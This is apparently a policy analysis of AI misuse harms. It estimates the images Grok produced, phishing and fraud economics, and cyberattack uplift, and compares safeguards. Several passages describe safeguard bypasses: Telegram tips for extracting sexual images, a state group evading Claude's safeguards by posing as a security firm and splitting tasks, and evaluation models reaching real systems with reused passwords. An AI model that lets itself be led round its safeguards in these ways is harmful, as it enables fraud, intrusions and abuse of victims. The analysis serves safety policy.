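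*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted between December 31 and January 8, a fourteenfold increase from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The new feature and Musk's publicity came so close together that the count can't show how much each contributed.

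Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 without filtering for content and used a Google model to classify them.

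| Estimate | Period | What it counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | January 1–7 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | December 29 – January 8 | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65% |
| Bouchaud | December 25 – January 1 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |

Conger and colleagues' share works out to 1.8 million images, and CCDH's to just over 3 million. In a random sample of 20,000, the sampling error on a figure of 65% is less than one percentage point, so the definitions matter far more than the sampling. CCDH's count would include a picture of a man in a bikini that he had requested himself as a joke, as Musk did. CCDH did not say how many images lacked the subject's consent, according to an AFP story carried by SpaceDaily. The detection company Copyleaks, which tried to count only nonconsensual images, found about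 one a minute in the stream it watched on December 31, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. CCDH's average for sexualised images of every kind was 190 a minute.

Consent was probably still rare. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok were to somebody else's post, although this includes ordinary questions as well as image requests. Only 6% of the images showed recognisable public figures, so most of the people in them were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

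The estimate for children depends on a much smaller count. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which it checked by hand, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026). It scaled this count up to an estimated 23,338, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Allowing for sampling error, the range is about 19,000 to 28,000.

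Bouchaud's sample suggests fewer such images than CCDH estimated. Google's model classified 2% of the sample as showing somebody aged 18 or younger, and a manual search of those images found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire. The same rate over CCDH's 11-day period would give about 7,000. But Bouchaud's sample mostly covers the days before the surge, and the search would have missed any child the model classified as an adult, so CCDH's figure is probably closer to the true number. Both methods involve guessing ages from appearance.

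### What X and the regulators did

On January 8, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. A week later it said nobody could use the account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that verified users had made 22% of the images before the first change and virtually all afterwards. By mid-January, the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10%. If paying users kept making images at their old rate, the two changes together would have cut the flow of such pictures on X by more than 95%.

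The limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private, some far more explicit. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator. X was also slow to remove what Grok had already posted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still up on January 15. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found explicit material on Grok's platform.

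Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on January 12. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation the same day and in October narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom can fine X up to £18m or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission began its own investigation on January 26. Neither investigation had led to a decision by early December. In July xAI sued a user who had made sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026). In November Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies, alleging that they misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also claims that offering Grok with such inadequate safeguards is an unlawful trade practice, according to Popular AI's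 *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026). The courts have not ruled on either claim.

### What the wave implies for bypasses

Hardly any of this required a bypass, since simple, direct requests were enough, according to AI Forensics. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that X never mentioned Grok in its first three annual risk reports under EU law. According to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The January wave is therefore evidence about weak safeguards.

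It is still useful for judging bypasses, because it gives a rough idea of how many people will make such images when a popular site lets them. A bypass that anyone could copy from a forum would let some of those people make them again. At Conger and colleagues' lower estimate, Grok was producing about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. If a public bypass brought back only 5% of that, it would add 10,000 images a day, or 70,000 in total if the developer took a week to fix it. The 5% is a guess, and the share would depend on how much effort the bypass took. Some users were willing to make an effort. Indicator cites a 404 Media report that people were exchanging tips on Telegram for getting sexual images out of Grok.

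Such a bypass could be very narrow, since it only has to unlock one behaviour. It would also add little to what people could already do on "nudification" sites, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes. An assessor using the severity scale from the Fable 5 dispute would probably score its capability gain as zero and assess it no further.

Harm doesn't rise in exact proportion to the number of images. According to Conger and colleagues, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, or about 11 each. The eleventh video of the same person probably adds less harm than the first. The audience matters too, because a picture posted under a woman's own photo, where her friends and colleagues will see it, is likely to hurt her more than one that stays on a stranger's phone. But the number of possible victims is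 practically unlimited, and a new victim suffers no less because there are already many others.

### Phishing emails

Each fraudulent message can also do harm, by costing the victim money. Heiding and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent phishing emails to 101 participants in four groups and recorded how many clicked the link. Generic emails got 12% to click, and emails by human experts got 54%. An AI system that researched each person, built a profile of their weak points and wrote the email also got 54%. With some human help, it got 56%.

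If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 25 people. The gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be due to chance, but the tie between AI and the experts is much less certain, since the results are compatible with a true difference of 25 percentage points in either direction. The models are also two years old. Newer ones can probably write better emails, although people may have become more suspicious since.

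Fraud, the standard example of volume uplift, can also involve capability uplift, depending on what the criminal did before. A criminal who used to send everybody the same email gets four and a half times as many clicks per message, which is a gain in capability. One who already researched every target gets about as many clicks per message as before, but with far less work, and so can approach many more people, which is a gain in volume.

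A click on a phishing link leads to theft only if the victim then enters a password or sends money, and many phishing emails never arrive. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, recognised well over 90% of phishing emails with few false alarms. A filter that stops 90% of phishing emails cancels out a tenfold increase in sending, as long as criminals don't learn to write emails that evade it.

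### How cheaper fraud reaches poorer people

A fraudster profits on average if the chance of success times the sum stolen is more than the cost of each attempt. Suppose researching and writing to one person costs $20 in labour, and 1% of people fall for it. The fraudster then has to steal more than $20 / 0.01, or $2,000, from each victim to make a profit. If a model cuts the cost to $2, that threshold falls to $200.

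Imagine a million people who differ only in how much a fraudster could take from them.

| Possible loss | People | Average takings per approach | Victims at $20 an approach | Victims at $2 an approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 50,000 | $50 | 500 | 500 |
| $1,000 | 250,000 | $10 | 0 | 2,500 |
| $300 | 500,000 | $3 | 0 | 5,000 |
| $100 | 200,000 | $1 | 0 | 0 |

The number of victims rises from 500 to 8,000, and total losses rise from $2.5m to $6.5m. Expected harm rises because there are sixteen times as many attempts, with the same chance of success, while the average damage falls by more than 80%. An analyst who looked only at the average loss might conclude that fraud was becoming less serious. The dollar total probably understates the harm too, because a person with little money can miss the rent after losing $300. No single theft would come close to the thresholds in laws on catastrophic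 risk.

The example assumes that a model reduces the whole cost of each approach. If each approach also involved $5 of expenses that a model couldn't reduce, such as buying contact details, the total would fall only from $25 to $7, and nobody in the $300 group would be worth approaching. The 1% would also shrink if many fraudsters wrote to the same people, because money taken by one wouldn't be available to the others.

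Safeguards can protect people in this example without stopping the fraudster completely. If getting past refusals and replacing closed accounts raised the cost of each approach by $1.50, to $3.50, the 5,000 victims in the $300 group would be spared. A bypass that removed the extra cost would put them at risk again. As with propaganda, though, a developer can't raise the cost above what the fraudster would pay to use an open-weight model instead.

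Fraudsters can also use their victims' money to buy advertising, which gets them the attention that propagandists struggle to get. In December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* (2026) reports that millions of deceptive adverts had generated billions of impressions in the EU, and that some used AI to impersonate public figures who had supposedly made money from an investment.

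### Fraud losses and AI's share of them

Americans reported $20.9bn of losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. Complaints rose by 17%, to 1,008,597, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, and the average loss rose by about 7%, to $20,700. Using the logarithmic method that Murray and colleagues use to divide up an increase, the number of complaints accounts for about 70% of the growth in losses. A complaint usually follows a successful fraud, so more complaints can mean a higher volume of attempts, a higher success rate or more reporting by victims.

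For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI. There were 22,364 of them, or 2% of all complaints, and they accounted for $893m, or 4% of losses, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. The average loss in these cases was about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. But iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632m of the total came from investment scams, which tend to be large with or without AI, so the higher average doesn't necessarily mean that AI makes each fraud more damaging.

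SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893m "a floor, not a ceiling", and the FBI accepts that the figure may be too low. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and they are more likely to notice a faked video of a celebrity than a well-written email, so the count probably misses most of the AI-written text that the volume argument is about. However, the $893m could overstate the harm AI has added, because some of these fraudsters would have stolen the same money without it, and some victims may have mentioned AI only because the fake investment was supposed to be an AI company.

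The Consumer Federation of America estimated that fraud losses in 2025, including unreported ones, were $148.2bn, of which $6.3bn came from AI-enabled fraud (beSpacific, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the second seems to be the FBI's total for AI-related complaints scaled up by the same factor. If so, it provides no new evidence about AI's share of fraud.

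The losses by age suggest there is room for the growth described in the break-even example. People aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7bn, compared with $4.6bn for people in their 30s and 40s, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Older people may be easier to deceive, but they also tend to have more savings. If fraudsters now choose them partly for their savings, cheaper approaches should gradually bring in younger and poorer victims. One sign of this would be that the average loss fell while complaints rose. The 2025 figures don't show this, since the average loss went up, but people who lose $300 may not bother to tell the FBI.

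### Whether people would use another tool

The main objection to spending money on these safeguards is that people who can't use one model will use another. For sexual images, alternatives are easy to find. An EU ban on nudification tools took effect on December 2, 2026, with fines of up to €35m or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. That afternoon nine of the ten leading sites were still online, according to research described in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, including over 6 million from the EU. People who don't want to use such a site can ask somebody else to make the picture. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studies a 4chan board where users post requests and others fulfil them, and finds that earlier research overlooked a shift towards targets who aren't celebrities.

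But nudification sites already existed in December 2025, when Grok's output rose fourteenfold. If they had been a good substitute, most people who wanted such pictures would already have been using them, and Grok would mainly have drawn users away from them. A fall in visits to those sites in January would support the objection, but none of the groups that studied Grok reported whether visits fell. It seems more likely that many of Grok's users would never have looked for a nudification site and made the images because the tool was in front of them and other people were doing it. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, similarly told Conger and colleagues that earlier tools had never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform.

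A safeguard keeps most of its value even if some users move to other sites. Suppose X's limits stopped 200,000 sexualised images a day, and 30% of the people responsible moved elsewhere and made half as many. They would make 30,000 images a day on the other sites, so the total would still fall by 170,000. Those images would also be less likely to appear under the victim's own posts. Closing a specialised site may have a smaller effect, because its users have already shown that they will search for such tools. However, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a 404 Media article that called the model-sharing site Civitai's 2025 ban on content depicting real people a major blow to the makers of such images, though this was a journalist's judgement rather than a measurement.

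The objection is much stronger for organised fraud, because a gang that sends a million emails a month can easily recover the cost of switching to an open-weight model. Direct evidence on how often fraudsters switch is scarce, partly because a developer who closes an account can't see where its owner goes next. A teenager who wants a fake picture of a classmate is more likely to give up after a refusal or two. A public bypass of an image safeguard may well therefore cause more additional harm than an equally easy bypass that helps professional fraudsters write emails.

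## Cyberattacks, where volume and capability rise together

Most frauds only require the model to write, but breaking into a company's network takes many different steps. Models that work as agents can now carry out most of these steps with little human help. A single bypass can therefore help a skilled criminal attack more companies and help an unskilled one break into a company for the first time, which makes volume uplift and capability uplift especially hard to tell apart.

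### How spending can replace skill

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to break into and take over. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended network, and a full takeover requires 32 steps. Anterola and colleagues list results for several generations of models. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, averaged 1.7 steps, though with a smaller computing budget than later models. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 took over the whole network in two of ten runs and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten.

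Suppose an attacker has only the weaker of those two models. If runs are independent, four runs of GPT-5.5 have a 59% chance of producing at least one takeover, about the same as a single run of Mythos Preview. At a real company, three failed intrusions might alert somebody before the fourth, so the better model would keep more of its advantage. (Ten runs also leave plenty of room for luck. GPT-5.5's true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.)

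Spending more on a single run also helps. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved results on this range by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Each further gain of the same size takes about ten times as many tokens, so money can't replace skill indefinitely. Whether the extra tokens allow more attempts or a better one depends on what counts as one attempt, as with phishing emails and campaigns. Because the token budget affects the results, Anterola and colleagues want any capability threshold based on such a test to specify the budget.

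Models are also improving fastest at the attacks that used to need the most skill. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes continued improvement on self-contained hacking challenges but a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. This difference is to be expected, since small gains at many steps multiply.

### What the risk models attribute to each factor

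Murray and colleagues tried to measure each kind of uplift separately in nine types of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies. For each, they first estimated the yearly harm with little or no AI. In the scenario for ransomware against smaller firms, ten gangs each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim about $800,000. The expected harm is about $102m a year.

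They then estimated how the numbers would change if attackers had unrestricted use of the best AI available in autumn 2025, or of a hypothetical AI that could do every task in two hacking benchmarks. With the 2025 models, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most in amateur phishing. It was significantly higher still with the hypothetical AI.

No single factor explained these increases. Volume uplift was largest for amateur phishing and for data breaches, where attackers log in with stolen credentials. The data-breach scenario is close to pure volume uplift, because 2025 models did not improve the chance of success. The chance of success also did not improve for state espionage, but it did in the other seven scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor in any scenario, because attackers who tried more often were assumed to risk arrest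 or run short of infrastructure.

Evidence for target uplift, the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims, was weak. AI increased the number of gangs attacking small firms with ransomware but hardly changed the number attacking large ones. For critical infrastructure, the number of attackers targeting large sites grew relative to the number targeting small ones, but successful attacks on large sites grew less. Here, AI seems to have encouraged people to attempt harder targets more than it helped them succeed.

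In the ransomware scenario, modest gains at individual steps compound. On the most likely estimates, 2025 models raise the chance of getting into a small firm's network from about 60% to 66%, and the chance of then running malicious software from about 50% to 61%. The other steps improve less or not at all. Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gives an 11% chance of success instead of 6.4%, an increase of about 70%, while the number of gangs rises only from ten to twelve. Murray and colleagues warn against multiplying most-likely values, so these figures are only a rough guide. The ranges are also very wide, and the estimate for the number of gangs goes from about four to 58.

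Almost all of these numbers come from simulated experts. Nine human specialists estimated AI's effect in one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller firms. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%.

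If the simulated experts were 70% too low on both the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, they would put the number of attacks at 9% of the human figure (0.3 × 0.3), while their estimates of success would hardly change. The finding that attempts never contribute most may therefore partly reflect the use of simulated rather than human experts.

In the two scenarios where AI reduced harm, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the simulated experts reasoned, plausibly, that 2025 tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which by itself lowered the averages. One of the human experts gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI figure, apparently because they overlooked that figure. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

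The 2025 results are also out of date. According to Anterola and colleagues, by July 2026 the best models could complete about 93% of the tasks in one of the two benchmarks, but only about 10% of those in the other. The results for the hypothetical AI are probably more relevant now.

### Who causes the extra harm, and how

Anterola and colleagues model a more recent AI, at the level of Mythos Preview, and assume that anyone can use it over the internet. They divide an estimated $500bn of yearly cybercrime among ten kinds of attack and calculate how much the AI would add to each, for a total of $67.9bn a year. Low-skill, high-volume attackers account for $49.65bn of this, skilled intrusions into large companies for $18bn, and the most advanced attackers for $0.25bn.

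The $50bn and $18bn figures are for different types of attacker, and each includes both volume and capability uplift, because both groups make more attempts and succeed more often. In the phishing estimate, for instance, criminals without AI make 80 million attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $10,000, for a total of $80bn. AI adds 16 million attempts, of which 12% succeed, and so adds $19.2bn. At the old success rate, the same attempts would have added $16bn, so the other $3.2bn comes from the higher rate.

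The same calculation for the other attacks gives a different picture of the total:

| Source of extra harm | Low-skill, high-volume attacks | Skilled intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Extra attempts at the old success rate | $40.25bn | $15bn |
| Higher success rate on the extra attempts | $9.4bn | $3bn |
| Total counted in the model | $49.65bn | $18bn |
| Higher success rate on existing attempts (not counted) | $66.5bn | $30bn |

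More than 80% of the harm in the model therefore comes from volume, even for skilled intrusions. But the model applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts. It assumes the original 80 million phishing attempts still succeed 10% of the time, with no improvement from AI. If they also reached 12%, phishing alone would cost another $16bn. Applying the higher rates to the original attempts by both groups of attackers would add $96.5bn in harm, much more than the $55.25bn from extra attempts at the old rates.

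The omission seems hard to justify because existing criminals would presumably use the AI model too, though they may well account for some of the extra attempts. Whether volume or capability matters more in this analysis depends on that one assumption.

The inputs are also guesses. Anterola and colleagues describe them as their own priors and say they adjusted the ten baseline amounts to add up to $500bn. They call the dominance of low-skill attacks a modelling choice. For skilled intrusions they use a success rate of 60%, taken from Mythos Preview's six takeovers in ten runs on a simulated network. Their step-by-step estimate for the same kind of attack is 8.4%, which would reduce the $18bn to about $2.5bn. They note this sevenfold gap but do not resolve it.

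### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Test results can show what has improved, though they don't measure harm. To use an unknown software flaw, an attacker has to find it and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined these skills separately and found much clearer progress in writing exploits than in finding flaws.

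Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anthropic's own tests are also evidence of better attacks. Earlier models could rarely write an exploit that let an attacker run any code they liked, while Mythos Preview often could.

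The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret, because the number found depends on how much people search as well as how good the search is. Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview so they could secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations, which exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. However, the programme came with up to $100m of credits for using Anthropic's models. If the yield per dollar had stayed the same, spending 3.6 times as much on searching would have produced the May figure with no improvement in ability.

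The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, had reportedly searched it with several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview. The new model found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good. It could also mean that curl had few flaws left for any tool to find.

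Mythos Preview produced fewer false alarms, which saves a great deal of human work. Suppose a specialist can check 20 suspected flaws a day. If 10% of a model's reports are correct, the specialist confirms two flaws a day, and if 80% are correct, 16. The more accurate model may not find any flaw that the other would have missed, but it lets a small team confirm eight times as many in the same time. An attacker would benefit in the same way and could carry out more attacks. Because the added volume comes from the model's greater accuracy, the usual division between volume uplift and capability uplift hardly applies.

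Two of the companies in Project Glasswing, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, also noted that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. This is capability uplift, because it lets attackers do real damage with flaws that companies might have left unrepaired.

### A harder network for $168

By the end of 2026, The Last Ones was no longer a very difficult test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes results on the institute's hardest range, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both of OpenAI's Astra models took over the network in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 a run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes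 and cost about $50.

With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate on this network is likely above 78%. GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes, so repeated runs did not make up for its lack of ability. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that the successful model's attacks were better.

The low cost suggests that more attacks will follow. In the earlier ransomware scenario, a gang of ten makes 200 attacks a year. Two hundred runs at $168 would cost $33,600, slightly more than the $30,000 that Murray and colleagues assume a Russian cybersecurity professional earns in a year. This comparison leaves out a lot, including the cost of bypassing safeguards, choosing victims and collecting ransoms. But if real intrusions were anywhere near this cheap, the supply of skilled labour would no longer limit the number of attempts.

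AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results suggest what someone might be able to do after a complete bypass, not what an ordinary customer can do. The test was also easier than an attack on a well-run company, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

An outside test suggests that the improvement AISI measured on an undefended network may be much smaller against a company with an attentive security team. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the two were almost level on evading detection, at 52% and 51%, and an undefended network doesn't require that skill. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could exploit a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

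Many companies have no such team. Murray and colleagues assume that smaller firms generally cannot detect an intruder's traffic or the copying of large numbers of files. For those firms, a test without defenders is fairly realistic, and Zero Energy's security controls may well be stronger than their own. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the result by publishing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC advises organisations to reassess their resilience now.

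### Attacks on real organisations

The best-known case of an attack run mostly by AI is an espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used the company's coding tool to target about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in only at a few important decisions. The attackers bypassed the safeguards by claiming to be a security firm doing defensive tests and by splitting the work into tasks that each looked harmless.

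This is mainly evidence of more attacks. State-sponsored groups could already break into such organisations, but AI let them pursue many targets with few people. Without a similar campaign run by hand to compare it with, nobody can say whether the success rate rose or fell. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, which fits the prediction from Murray and colleagues' model that 2025 tools would cause friction for skilled attackers. The group evidently thought the labour saved was worth the trouble. The campaign was also part of a wider change. foxphilip points out in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the *International AI Safety Report* treated AI cyber risk as largely hypothetical in 2025 but described semi-autonomous attacks by state-level actors a year later.

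For most of 2026, the surge in ordinary attacks that many people expected did not appear. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. This was still largely true in early November, when the head of the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

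These statements don't necessarily conflict. If criminals use AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand, the number of AI-assisted attacks can rise sharply while the total number of attacks hardly changes. The NCSC's statement is stronger evidence that attackers have adopted AI than that they are doing more harm with it.

The UK cyber agency's description of the attacks fits volume uplift almost exactly. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the AI tools give a typical attacker no new capability. The changes are in speed, scale, persistence and cost. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

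But a tool that adds nothing for a typical attacker may still let beginners carry out ordinary intrusions, which the NCSC would see only as more attacks on old weaknesses. A highly capable model may also get in by simple means, since it doesn't need a sophisticated exploit if an old password works. In summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Investigators who look only at how an intruder got in could therefore mistake capability uplift for volume uplift.

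The NCSC attributes much of the recent rise to software made for authorised security testing, which attackers combine with cheap open-weight models or with hosted models they access through illegal resellers. Better safeguards on hosted models would not have stopped the attacks that used open-weight ones, but developers can find and close the accounts that the resellers depend on.

### What blocking costs defenders

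Defenders look for the same flaws as attackers, so a model that finds them can help either. Participants in Project Glasswing reported large benefits. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's testing of its defences in under three weeks. The NCSC's head said that by November 2026 large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the developers of Linux had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

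A defender who finds a flaw can also do more good than an attacker who finds one does harm, because one repair to a widely used program can protect everyone who installs it, while an attacker has to exploit the flaw on one system after another.

But the repair helps only after people install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Suppose 10,000 companies use a program, and each day 10% of those still exposed install the repair. If attackers need 20 days to write an exploit, about 1,200 companies are still exposed when it is ready. If a model cuts that to two days, 8,100 are still exposed. The exploit is no better, but it can hit nearly seven times as many companies. This is why Epoch AI expects that companies would have to install repairs much faster if models like Mythos became widely available.

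Attackers can also use AI more freely than defenders can. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argues that this will probably cause AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep up. When an attacker's agent makes a mistake, the attacker has usually lost one attempt, but a hospital may have to cancel operations if its agent makes a mistake while changing its systems. The hospital therefore has good reason to keep a person in charge of every change, which slows it down.

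Neither of the two risk models includes any of this. Murray and colleagues leave out defenders' responses because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. Anterola and colleagues set the benefit to defenders at zero, but they calculate that their total would fall from $67.9bn to $43.1bn if defensive AI prevented half of the added harm from low-skill attacks, and to $18.25bn if it prevented all of that harm. They think defensive AI is most mature against phishing and common malicious software, though they call this a judgement, not a measurement. If they are right, their model overstates harm most for high-volume attacks.

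A safeguard that blocks both attackers and defenders could increase harm. Suppose a model would let attackers carry out 200 extra intrusions a month and let defenders prevent 300. Blocking both uses would leave companies with 100 more intrusions a month than if the model were freely available. If both sides could get half of the benefit from an open-weight model anyway, blocking would prevent 100 intrusions but stop defenders from preventing 150, a net increase of 50. If the model instead enabled 300 intrusions and prevented 200, blocking would reduce harm in both cases. Nobody has good estimates of either number, and the balance probably changes over time, because attackers can use a new model the day they get it, while defenders may need months to fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

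Developers could try to avoid this problem by letting a model find flaws but not exploit them, since exploitation is where Mythos Preview improved most, but defenders would then have to check many more reports by hand. Epoch AI attributes the model's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at writing exploits, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. The use of exploits to confirm flaws was also part of the argument over Fable 5, whose bypass had produced the kind of demonstration that security teams use for this purpose.

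## Which safeguards limit volume and which deny capability

Stopping a model from writing exploits denies attackers a capability. A cap on requests per account only limits volume, which slows down a gang that attacks thousands of companies. These safeguards reduce different factors of expected harm, so a measure that works well against fraud may do almost nothing against a biological weapon.

| Safeguard | Factor it mainly reduces | Main weakness |
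|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Attempts per attacker | Attackers can open more accounts |
| Account monitoring and bans | Attempts, and sometimes the number of attackers | Banned users can return or switch models |
| Refusal training and classifiers | Chance of success | One good bypass can undo them |
| Fallback to a weaker model | Chance of success, down to the weaker model's level | The weaker model may be good enough |
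| Trusted access | Number of attackers with the full model | Impostors, stolen accounts and dishonest insiders |
| DNA-order screening | Chance of success | Some suppliers may not screen |
| Software patching | Chance of success | Companies install repairs slowly |
| Platform moderation | Audience, and so the damage per success | Platforms differ in how hard they try |

A limit of 1,000 messages a day would restrict a fraudster who wants to send 50,000 a week to 7,000. It would not affect a novice working in a laboratory. In the Active Site trial, participants with access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, which is probably fewer than many office workers send.

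Falling back to a weaker model can deny capability but does little to limit volume. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the classifiers fired consistently in every cyber test, so the model did almost exactly as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which answers the flagged requests. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no cyber uplift over Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 can presumably write scam messages as well as any fraudster needs, so sending fraudsters' requests there would hardly reduce their output.

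The protection also depends on which fallback model answers flagged requests. Fable 5's flagged biology requests went to Opus 4.8 at launch, but by August they went to the newer Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as less capable in biology than Fable 5. Someone whose request is flagged may therefore get better help than in June. The fallback model also needs good safeguards of its own. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1 was on the fallback model.

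### Vetting users and defending later steps

Trusted access reduces the number of attackers who can use the full model. Anterola and colleagues estimate that releasing an AI at the level of Claude Mythos Preview to the public would add $67.9bn of cybercrime a year. To keep the addition below $1bn, they calculate, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release gives them. For $500m, the figure is 0.74%. They call these percentages audit targets and don't assume that any existing programme meets them. An auditor would need to know, among other things, how often false applicants pass the identity checks and how often criminals take over approved accounts.

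Suppose a developer approves 10,000 organisations and 0.1% of them, or ten, are impostors. Ten extra criminals would make little difference to the total amount of fraud. If the restricted capability could help somebody start a pandemic, ten may be far too many. Identity checks also can't stop a real scientist with bad intentions, such as the biodefence researcher whom the FBI held responsible for the 2001 anthrax attacks.

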